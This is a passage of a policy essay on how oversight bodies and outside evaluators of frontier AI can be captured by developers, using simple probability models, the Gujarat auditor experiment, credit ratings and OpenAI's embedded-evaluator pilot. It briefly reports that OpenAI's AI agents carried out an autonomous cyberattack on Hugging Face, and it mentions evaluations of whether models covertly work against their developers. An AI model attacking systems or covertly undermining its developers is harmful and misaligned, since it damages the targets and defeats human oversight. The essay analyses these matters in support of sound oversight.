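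Greater integrity alone could not close the gap. *S* can never exceed *c*, so even an incorruptible body with a *c* of 0.4 would do worse than the compromised one, whose *S* is 0.45. The best reform depends on where a body starts. For the body that excludes developers, raising *c* by 0.1 adds 0.09 to its chance of success, while lowering *b* by 0.1 adds only 0.04. For the body with developers inside, the same changes add 0.05 and 0.09 respectively.

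The arrangement in which developers build tools without voting does best, but this assumes that the tools give them little influence. It would fall behind the body with developers inside if *b* rose above about 0.36. A more likely failure is that developers build tools that omit whatever they don't want measured. That would lower *c*, and the arrangement also falls behind if *c* drops below 0.53. A queue for testing lowers *c* too. If the body tests only 12 of every 20 models, its overall *c* drops from 0.7 to 0.42 and its success rate falls to 0.36, no better than exclusion.

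### What the formula leaves out

The best argument for accepting a loss at the start is that skill changes over time. Suppose the *c* of the body that excludes developers begins at 0.4 and rises by 0.05 a year as its staff learn. In the third year, it matches the body that includes them. If one dangerous model appears each year, both bodies can expect to stop 2.25 of the first five, and the excluding body is ahead from then on. This should appeal to a legislature that thinks the worst models are a decade away, but not to one that expects them within two years. However, *c* may fall instead if models become harder to test faster than the testers improve.

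The formula also leaves out false alarms. A body that called every model dangerous would have a *c* of 1 but would be useless. Excluding developers makes false alarms more likely, because their knowledge helps to avoid them.

Detecting a danger and reporting it honestly also achieve nothing unless somebody acts on the report. If *a* is the chance that a regulator or the developer holds back a model after an adverse report, the chance of success becomes *c*(1 − *b*)*a*. If *a* is 0.5, the best arrangement in the table would stop only about 30% of dangerous models. An evaluator that cannot block a release has to rely on someone else to act.

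Nobody has published values of *c* or *b* for any AI overseer, and the number of models an institute has tested is weak evidence of either. An overseer could estimate *c* by having a separate team plant known faults in a model and counting how many its testers find. No comparable exercise exists for *b*, because officials who know someone is watching are unlikely to suppress anything.

### Biased experts

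The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied the same trade-off in general terms in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, an expert knows the facts, and a decision-maker can hear the expert's claims but not check them. The more their interests differ, the less the expert can credibly tell the decision-maker.

Their standard example fits AI oversight quite well. Let a model's danger be a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The overseer wants restrictions that match the danger, and the developer wants them lower by an amount *d*. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the restrictions and what it wants. If *d* is 0.1, the developer can credibly report only whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The overseer then sets restrictions at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.85 or 0.35. A developer whose model is exactly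 at 0.7 would like restrictions of 0.6, halfway between those two levels, so it gains nothing by lying. If the developer gave an exact figure, the overseer would expect an understatement and wouldn't trust it. Once *d* reaches 0.25, the developer can't credibly report anything.

The overseer's average loss is 0.083 with no advice and 0.031 with this rough advice. It would be only 0.01 if the overseer let the developer decide, which counts against exclusion. But a larger bias reverses the result. When *d* is 0.3, the average loss from letting the developer decide is 0.09, so the overseer does better to ignore the developer. Whether to trust the developer therefore depends on how large its bias is compared with the overseer's ignorance, much as in the break-even condition.

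This also casts doubt on the *c* of 0.9 for the body that includes developers. Developers bring their knowledge, but they may not share it in a form that anyone can believe. An overseer that can check some of their claims learns more from the rest.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), separated the right to decide from effective control over the decision. An official who has the right but not the information will often accept an informed subordinate's proposal, because acting blindly would be worse. Suppose an overseer informs itself about a model with probability 0.2, and the developer does so with probability 0.8. The overseer is uninformed and the developer informed in 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of cases, and in those cases the developer's proposal decides the matter even if the developer has no vote. If the overseer raises its probability to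 0.6, that share falls to 32%.

Aghion and Tirole also found that close supervision can discourage a subordinate from investigating, because he expects his boss to overrule him. If the developer in the example responded by cutting its effort from 0.8 to 0.5, the chance that anyone was informed would fall from 84% to 80%, even though the overseer was working three times as hard. A legal duty on developers to test their own models would help to prevent this, so it would be sensible to pair one with any clause that takes away their votes.

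### Help first, independence later

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Demis Hassabis proposes a new American standards body that would use developers' help at first and then phase it out. The body would develop its first tests "in consultation with Frontier Labs" and eventually build the skill to write its own, which developers would not see in advance. It would update the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary until the procedure had proved "effective and robust". Industry would probably provide most of the money for talent and large-scale computing. Hassabis wants a majority of the board to be independent, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

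In the formula's terms, the plan starts near the arrangement in which developers build the tools, and should later combine a high *c* with a low *b*. This sequence is reasonable, because a body that refused all help in its first year would have very little to test with. The plan's weakness is that Hassabis says "eventually" without giving a date for the independent tests, an event that would trigger them, or any indication of who decides that the procedure is robust enough to become compulsory.

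The developers or the body's own managers could therefore keep the body dependent without breaking a promise. The developers could pay enough to run the existing tests but not enough to hire people to write new ones. While participation was voluntary, they could also withhold a model from the body if they disliked its new tests. The managers might find consultation comfortable and put off the change. Kahn reports a worrying precedent from FINRA, the model for the plan. FINRA labelled no firms in the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerage firms as "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in securities disputes and so has an interest in finding fault, identified at least 13 firms that it thought qualified.

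The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI backed the plan within about a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The plan may still be a good one, but its least specific part is the one that would reduce their influence. Kahn writes that Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who runs a non-profit safety laboratory, told reporters the plan needs a precise route from voluntary to mandatory testing.

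The charter could end the developers' right to be consulted after two years, but it would be better to tie the deadline to money. The companies' contributions would rise automatically each quarter until the body had its own tests, which would give the companies a financial reason to help it become independent. With a date alone, if the body were still unready after two years, its *c* might fall from 0.7 to 0.5, and with a *b* of 0.1 its success rate would drop from 0.60 to 0.45. The developers could then point to the decline as proof that the body needed them.

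Axios reported that Hassabis hoped the body would be at work before the end of 2026. In early December, the companies that had signed the White House accord were still setting dates for two more basic steps, neither of which gives the public an evaluator with its own tests. They agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

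### Separating specifications, infrastructure and evaluation

Nguyen and colleagues would accept the companies' help permanently, but only with part of the work. They divide oversight into three functions:

- Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and only money from outside the industry would pay for them.
- Infrastructure is the shared equipment and software for running tests. Industry would fund it through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
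- Evaluation is the testing itself. Institutions with a record of public service would do it, such as RAND, which has experience of classified research, working with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group.

This directs industry money to the work that costs the most and where the judgements seem most technical. It also gives evaluators a common set of tools, which makes their results comparable. Of the proposals considered here, it is closest to the arrangement with a success rate of 0.60, and it is more specific than Hassabis's plan about what is off limits to developers.

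But building infrastructure also involves judgements. Suppose the shared software stops each attempt at a cyberattack after one hour of computing, and a new model typically succeeds after five. Every evaluator using the default setting would report that the model had failed. The British institute's warning about cheap tests suggests that such a setting could matter a lot. The engineers who chose it might only have wanted to save money. The body that writes the specifications should therefore control the computing budget for each test and any other setting that can change a result.

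Each part of the design could also never be put in place. Congress could decline to fund the specifications, and without enough neutral funding, industry's existing practices would be the only standard available. Companies could build the infrastructure slowly, or build it for the dangers that worry them least. Evaluators would still need access to models. To address this last problem, Nguyen and colleagues propose a clause in which each company promises several years of funding together with access to its models, including those it uses only internally, so that it could not quietly withdraw either one.

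That clause is one of the most useful in these proposals, because a company that wanted to punish an evaluator would have to break a public agreement. But it has no force once the agreement expires, so an evaluator with a five-year agreement may begin to soften its reports in the fourth year. Staggered renewals would help, because an evaluator whose agreements with five developers expired in different years would never have to please all of them at once. A statute requiring access would remove the problem, if a legislature were willing to pass one.

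The proposal would also be difficult for the evaluators to carry out. Nguyen and colleagues concede that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. RAND and its partners would start with a lower *c* than the developers' own testing teams, so the early results would deserve only provisional confidence, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

### Borrowed staff and public computers

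Secondment, in which a company lends an employee for a fixed period, is the quickest way to fill a shortage of specialists. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that developers lend technical staff to build the shared instruments while the government creates a career path for evaluators, with scholarships in return for public service. According to DSIT (2026), Britain already brings outside specialists into government through its Expert Exchange Programme and a separate effort to recruit AI talent.

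A developer that lends testers to an evaluator controls how long they stay. Suppose an evaluator has 40 testers, including ten on loan from each of two developers. If one developer recalled its ten, the evaluator would lose a quarter of its testers, possibly a month before that developer's next release. Testers on loan may also favor their employer because it decides their promotions. The evaluator can limit both dangers by keeping loaned testers away from their employer's models, requiring a year's notice for any recall, and making sure that a permanent employee can operate everything the loaned testers build.

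Those rules alone do not produce permanent employees. An evaluator that can borrow excellent engineers for free will find it hard to persuade a finance ministry to pay for its own, so borrowing may become the norm even if the companies obstruct nothing. A charter could guard against this by limiting the share of testers on loan and lowering the limit each year, for example from 50% to 10% over five years.

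Public computing removes another dependence, on cloud companies. Britain launched Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol, in July 2025. An overseer with a machine like this can develop tests, analyse results and run any model whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are available to it. No cloud company can raise the price partway through the work or see the overseer's questions.

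A public computer can't run a closed model unless the developer hands over the weights, which developers guard more closely than anything else they own. A developer could refuse on security grounds, and might well be right if the public machine were easier to break into than its own. The most important tests therefore also require secure facilities and a legal right of access. Governments can also undermine public computing for oversight by giving the machine's time to scientists and start-ups with more popular projects. An overseer needs a guaranteed share of that time, including the right to displace other users before a major release.

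### Dependence that survives exclusion

Suppose a charter bars every AI developer from having any part in an overseer's board, staff or funding. The overseer's testers will probably still use AI models, because nobody can read 10,000 long transcripts in 30 days. They may have one company's model grade the answers of another's, and run the tests on a third company's cloud.

A supplier can then affect the results without attending a meeting. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 transcripts contain something dangerous, and the grading model finds 90 of them. The supplier then tightens the model's safeguards, and the model begins to refuse any text about pathogens. If 40 of the dangerous transcripts concern pathogens, the model now finds 54, which is 90% of the remaining 60. The safeguard may be good, and the supplier may not know that the overseer relies on the model.

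In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used a Chinese model to fight off an autonomous cyberattack because the safeguards on American models hampered its defence, according to a headline in Kahn's newsletter. The attack came from OpenAI's agents. A tester who needs to imitate an attacker would run into the same safeguards and would have to ask a company for an exemption.

Using a rival's model as a grader also creates a conflict of interest. A company gains if its model grades a competitor harshly, though two companies whose models grade each other may both gain from leniency. Shared blind spots are a more likely problem than deliberate bias, because developers train their models on similar material and deliberate bias would be risky for the companies. The overseer can look for both problems by having people read a random sample of transcripts, including ones that the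 grader passed.

The British government's new biosecurity programme shows how large this dependence can become. The programme has £165 million of public money, including £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab. Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, will add up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The face value of those credits exceeds the programme's whole public budget, even though the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued against relying "entirely on technology built overseas" when he promoted the wider package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

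Credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value, and the laboratory's announced purpose is to detect biological threats, so it is not an evaluator supported by gifts from the companies it evaluates. But its scientists may become the people in Britain who know most about how AI models could help someone make a pathogen. If the AI Security Institute asked them about a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic, it would be consulting people whose research depended on those two companies. A ban on company employees would not cover these scientists, and extending it to anyone who uses company credits would exclude the whole laboratory.

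Models with public weights make an overseer less dependent on suppliers, because it can keep its own copy that no supplier can withdraw or alter. This used to mean accepting a much weaker grader, but the gap has narrowed. Kahn describes Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A Western security institute would have reason to be wary of relying on a Chinese model, but it could run one on a machine with no outside connection and compare its grades with an American model's.

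For cloud services, the overseer can hold contracts with two suppliers and avoid testing a developer's models on computers that belong to the developer or its investors. It should also rehearse losing a supplier. The testers could test a model with planted faults, then repeat the test during a week without one of the suppliers. If they found 70 of 100 faults the first time and only 40 the second, losing that supplier would lower the overseer's *c* from 0.7 to 0.4, the same drop that excluding the developers caused in the table.

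## Who pays the evaluators and who chooses them

An oversight body can replace every supplier and still depend on developers through the evaluators whose reports it reads. A developer may have the power to pay an evaluator, choose it, grant it access to models and staff, and approve what it publishes. Any one of these powers can be enough for the developer to control the oversight body, even if industry has no votes on it.

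Suppose a board of nine public members forbids the release of any AI model without a favourable report from an outside evaluator. (The case and its figures are invented.)

- If the developer pays, an evaluator that earns $2 million a report and hopes for four more next year risks $8 million by writing an unfavourable one.
- If the developer chooses, it can compare an evaluator that detects 80% of dangerous models with one that detects 30%, and hire the second. Both are honest, so the board has nothing to object to.
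- If the developer grants access, it can offer five days with the finished model and no records of its training. The evaluator then reports truthfully that it found no sign of deception.
- If the developer approves publication, it can remove the most damaging test as confidential, and the board votes on what is left.

Taking one power away from the developer may achieve little if it keeps the others. For example, a public fund that pays evaluators is not much use if the developer decides which evaluator gets the money. Developers can also have varying degrees of control over publication. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), a questionnaire for AI companies, listed arrangements ranging from evaluators publishing without the company's approval after the model's release to the company publishing the report itself after reviewing it.

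### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies can no longer choose and pay their auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996 a court-ordered scheme had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the regulator readings of air and water pollution. On paper, an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings they reported.

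The sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat, that were subject to the audit rule. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
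- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited plants of this class themselves.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. In a survey about six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the other plants, and the dirtiest plants had made most of the reduction. Duflo and colleagues think the dirtiest plants cut pollution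 because they expected the regulator, which reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, to receive more reliable reports.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. These firms reported more truthfully when a third party assigned and paid them than when the plant did, so the difference is hard to explain by better auditors having joined the new system. It also suggests that an evaluator's good character does little to make up for a bad contract.

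The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues have non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They also argue that the parts depend on each other, because higher pay without re-checks leaves room for bribes, and re-checks without random assignment still leave auditors with a reason to be known as lenient. An AI law that copied only the central pool might therefore not produce the same result. The researchers raised the pool's money for the study, so it is still unclear who would pay for a permanent one.

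### Why AI is harder to re-check

A re-check in Gujarat meant measuring the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment. AI evaluation has no settled equivalent. Two competent teams can test a model for the same danger and disagree because one gave the model better tools or more time. If an evaluator's pay depended on matching a second team, its safest choice would be the method the second team was likely to use. An evaluator that found a new danger would lose its bonus if the second team missed it.

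Even a willing and capable evaluator may not know what to measure. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, investigated with OpenAI's permission. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt later wrote that there were no good ways to oversee many agents working together. Planting known faults in a model would give a re-check known answers to compare against, but only for the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant.

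Random assignment also needs many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had dozens of certified firms, but if only three organisations can test a frontier model properly, a developer knows that each has a one-in-three chance of getting its next model, and it can reward or punish all three. The three may not be interchangeable either, because a group that studies the inner workings of models cannot simply replace one that tests them for cyberattacks.

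The industry could afford the cost, but today's public evaluators could not. If 20 models a year each needed an evaluation at a hypothetical price of $2 million, and a second team repeated a fifth of the evaluations, the pool would need $48 million a year, several times the American testing centre's whole budget. Each repeat would also add a security risk, because a second team would have access to the developer's systems.

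Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. Without a comparable penalty, better AI evaluations might inform the public without affecting which models developers release.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency would not give the top rating, AAA, the bank took its business to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but any penalty for an inaccurate rating would come years later and was never large enough to threaten their survival. An agency that refused to give banks the ratings they wanted would have immediately lost its share of a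 booming market.

Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite support the incentives part of this story. Griffin and Tang (2011) found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex loan securities more accurately than the business-oriented team whose ratings the agency sold, and that the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and one paid by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

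This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because the agencies also had ordinary reasons to be wrong, such as optimistic forecasts of house prices. But it does show why paying an evaluator in advance is not enough. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to upfront payment for their ratings, which stops a client from withholding the fee over a bad rating but still lets the client hire a different agency next time.

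### Licensed private verifiers

Several proposals for AI would build a similar market on purpose. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball proposes that government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. A developer that opted in would get protection from lawsuits over harm caused by people who misuse its models. The certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, with safeguards to stop them from lowering their standards to attract developers. Fathom, a non-profit with which Ball is affiliated, calls such bodies independent verification organisations.

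As introduced in 2025, California's bill SB 813 let the state's attorney general designate private certifiers and gave developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. AB 1405, a bill from the same session, required auditors to enrol with the state.

Scholl objects that developers would shop for the fastest and cheapest certifier, as the banks did. The threat of losing its licence might not deter a certifier from being lenient. Suppose leniency earns it an extra $5 million a year, with a 5% chance each year that the government notices and revokes a licence worth $40 million. The expected loss is $2 million a year, so the certifier still profits. Customers may not object either, because the harm an AI model does may fall on other people, whereas the buyer of a building wants it to meet the fire code.

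Random assignment would stop shopping for certifiers, but Scholl argues that it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. He is right about competition for clients, but the Gujarat auditors competed for bonuses that depended on accuracy, and a government could let AI certifiers compete on accuracy for a larger share of the assignments. That requires someone who can tell which certifier was more accurate. Scholl's objection is therefore most serious for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure, which is also where better tests are most needed.

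### The White House Accord

According to The National Law Review, the accord that six companies signed in September 2026 has four layers. A company sets internal controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees both groups' reports.

The company keeps all four powers. The accord sets no qualifications for auditors, has no test of their independence, and gives the government no part in selecting or approving them. It also doesn't require the company to publish the reports. A company that hired a demanding auditor and published all the findings would be doing so voluntarily.

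The easiest improvement would be to make the accord's board committees responsible for hiring and paying the auditor. American law already requires this for financial audits of listed companies, where the duty belongs to the audit committee rather than to managers. The change would separate the auditor from the executives who want to release the model, but not from the company, because directors also answer for the company's commercial success.

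### Evaluators inside the companies

The companies have gone furthest in promising to give up control over access. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators inside the company, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same, promising "employee-like access". Amodei has also argued that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, according to Financial Express.

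*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into terms a contract could contain. Evaluators would have the same access as the company's own staff who assess similar risks, including to documents and people. The two sides would agree on access, security, independence and legal protection in advance. Evaluators would assess continuously, report publicly at least once a quarter, and list any recommendations the company had not yet acted on.

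OpenAI's first agreements, signed with four research organisations for a pilot and announced on 16 November, give less than that. The table draws on the terms reported by Mother Jones, ITPro (*OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*) and Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on its access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to and may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons |
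| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run, though METR sets its own priorities within it; narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access", without a definition |

In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams. Mother Jones concludes that the assessments are not truly independent. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions Mother Jones lists come largely from the companies' own announcements. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilot and calls the evaluators credible, but he thinks the pilot falls clearly short of what Altman promised.

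In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. This is a fair defence of a first attempt, but a weaker defence of letting the company draw up the list, since Charnock and colleagues had published a stronger starting point two months before.

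The terms on publication are better. As Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers will at least know that something is missing, though perhaps not what.

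The principles for outside assessors that OpenAI published in September include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible when criminals could soon exploit a flaw, but developers could also use it as an excuse to hold back findings that are merely embarrassing. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* makes a usable distinction between security vulnerabilities that have a specific technical fix, which developers are warned about in advance, and most problems with a model's behaviour, which it puts in a separate category.

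Goodfire's position is different because the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is a good sign of its independence. But most evaluators would care far more about a possible sale of that size than about any fee, so a rule on payment should also require evaluators to disclose acquisition talks.

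### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company learns a great deal from employees, who know where to look. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that they "help you find your blind spots". She also said that no evaluator in the pilot can read OpenAI's internal messages. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An unlisted employee with doubts about a model would therefore have to reveal herself to OpenAI before discussing them with Apollo.

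A dispute at OpenAI had already shown why that might worry her. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the main technical contact for the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research.

OpenAI and the researchers it fired disagree about the reason. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR, without giving details. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed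 that access for her work and had been unable to get it removed. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites 'significant breach of trust'*, Korbak wrote that he believed the real reason for his dismissal was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR, whose article KJZZ carried, that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a public statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it cited an internal investigation and a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. The company did not say what the breach was. It also said it agreed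 with the researchers' main recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It signed those contracts the following month. METR declined to comment.

Nothing made public so far settles who is right. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it cannot lawfully or decently publish, and the three fired researchers cannot disprove an accusation that nobody has specified. Colleagues deciding whether to talk to an evaluator have to guess. In a letter quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

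A written rule would help whichever account of the facts is correct. It could name the evaluator's staff, bind them to the company's confidentiality terms, and state that telling them something relevant to their assessment is not a leak. The company could still dismiss someone for reading private email, but dismissing someone for talking to the evaluator would break its own rule, and a law could add a penalty.

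### Where the money could come from

A developer that neither chooses its evaluator nor edits the report may still be able to cut off the evaluator's funding, so the practical question about any funding source is who can stop the money.

| Source | Who can cut it off | What makes that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from members, as at FINRA | A member that leaves, if membership is voluntary; whoever sets the rate | Compulsory membership |
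| Levy on computing providers | The providers, until a law compels them; then the legislature | A rate fixed in statute |
| Public appropriation | The legislature, usually every year | Funding for several years at once |
| Philanthropy | Each donor | Many donors and a reserve |
| Irrevocable trust | Nobody, for money already given; the founder, for any further gift | A sum large enough to live on |

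FINRA can rely on its members' fees because it has more than 3,000 member firms, and most brokers that deal with the public must belong. Losing one firm would not reduce its income much, and a firm that left would have to give up most of its business. A voluntary body funded equally by five developers would lose a fifth of its income if one left. Compulsory fees prevent that, but the members still share an interest in keeping the rate low. FINRA's board sets the fees and the SEC reviews them, so the board's industry governors can influence the overseer's budget but do not have final control over it.

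Thomas's levy on computing providers would mean that developers no longer control the payment. If the providers sell $200 billion of computing a year, a 0.05% levy would raise $100 million. They would probably pass the cost on to their customers, so developers would end up paying much of it. That wouldn't affect independence, because a developer that disliked a report would have no payment to withhold. The income would also grow with the industry, as the evaluator's workload does. But the largest providers have invested in developers, and if the levy were voluntary, they could withhold payment on a developer's behalf.

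Public funding frees an evaluator from relying on the companies for money but makes it dependent on politicians, some of whom the companies help to elect. If its budget is set annually, politicians have a chance each year to punish it for a report they dislike.

METR relies on donations. As of 2025 it took no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepted free access to models and free computing credits. Refusing fees still leaves METR dependent on the companies for access and on donors for salaries. A donor may own shares in a developer or lose interest. Relying on donations also limits how many models a non-profit can test. And a legislature can't safely make a test compulsory if the only organisation able to run it might lose its largest donor.

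Meta's Oversight Board is funded through an irrevocable trust, the strongest protection for money already given. Two of its members, writing in Tech Policy Press, recommend irrevocable funding for AI overseers too, along with fixed, staggered terms and removal only for cause. They have an obvious stake in the reputation of this oversight model. The board has issued more than 200 decisions, and Meta must follow its orders to leave a post up or take it down. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of its roughly 300 recommendations, wholly or in part.

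An evaluator that spends $40 million a year would use up a $200 million trust in five years and then have to ask the founder for more. To cover its spending from a 4% annual return, it would need $1 billion, which a group of frontier developers could afford but none has offered. A trust also protects only the overseer's ability to keep working. Zuckerberg rewrote Facebook's speech rules without the Oversight Board, and he did not need to touch its funds to do so.

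## Dividing oversight among several bodies

Even if an overseer has secure funding and honest evaluators, a company that wins over the overseer's board gains everything the board controls. Dividing authority is meant to leave no single body worth capturing. If three bodies can each block a company's model, the company has to win over all three. Like enlarging the board, this raises the price of capture, though probably not by enough to deter a developer with $1 billion at stake.

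There are three ways to divide authority:

- Division by function gives each body a different job, such as writing tests, running them or issuing licences. The proposal by Nguyen and colleagues to separate specifications, infrastructure and evaluation is an example.
- Division by level of government gives states, nations and international bodies authority over the same companies.
- Duplicate authority gives two or more bodies the same power, so that one can act if another does not.

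Ways of dividing oversight differ greatly in how well they resist capture. When bodies are divided by function, each often relies on the work of the one before it. If a company captures the body that writes the tests, honest testers will run bad tests, and honest licensing officials will approve models based on the results.

### Three bodies and one release

Suppose three bodies oversee the release of AI models, and incumbents have a 0.3 chance of capturing each one, independently of the others. (The figures are invented.) If any one body can stop a release, incumbents who want a dangerous model released must capture all three:

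0.3³ = 0.027, or 2.7%

If all three must agree before they can stop a release, capturing one is enough:

1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, or 65.7%

If each body independently has a 30% risk of capture, relying on a single body leaves a 30% risk that incumbents can prevent it from stopping a release. Three bodies that can each stop a release alone cut that risk to less than a tenth of its level, while three that must act together more than double it. If two of the three must agree, incumbents need to capture two, and the risk is 21.6%. In general, if *k* of *n* bodies must agree to stop a release, incumbents must capture *n* − *k* + 1 of them.

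When three bodies each perform a necessary part of oversight, the capture of any one of them is enough to spoil the result. If each has an independent 30% risk of capture, the overall risk is 65.7%. Dividing oversight by function can still be worthwhile if it makes each body harder to capture, for example by relieving a safety agency of a duty to promote the industry. However, each of the three specialised bodies would need a risk of about 11% or less to match one general body with a 30% risk.

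### When captures happen together

Separate bodies are rarely independent. They may share a funder, hire from the same few companies or rely on the same developers' data. Suppose there is some chance that a shared weakness lets incumbents capture all three bodies at once. Otherwise, incumbents may capture each body independently of the others, with a probability set to keep its overall risk of capture at 30%.

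| Chance that a shared weakness delivers all three | Risk if any one can stop a release | Risk if two must agree | Risk if all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7% | 21.6% | 65.7% |
| 10% | 11.0% | 21.4% | 57.7% |
| 20% | 20.2% | 23.4% | 46.4% |
| 30% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

With a 10% chance of a shared failure, the risk under separate vetoes is four times as high as it would be if the bodies failed independently, even though no single body is easier to capture. At 30%, the three bodies are in effect one body. The rule that two must agree loses much less protection because it depends less on independence.

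AI overseers probably belong in the lower rows. The hypothetical board that adopted the developers' threshold had only the developers' data, and two more boards with the same data would probably have voted the same way. A designer who can make only one improvement may do better to give an existing body its own source of evidence than to create another body.

### What many vetoes cost

Giving each body its own veto also increases the number of safe models blocked by mistake. If each of three bodies wrongly blocks a safe model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one will block 27% of safe models. If two must agree to block a model, the figure is 2.8%.

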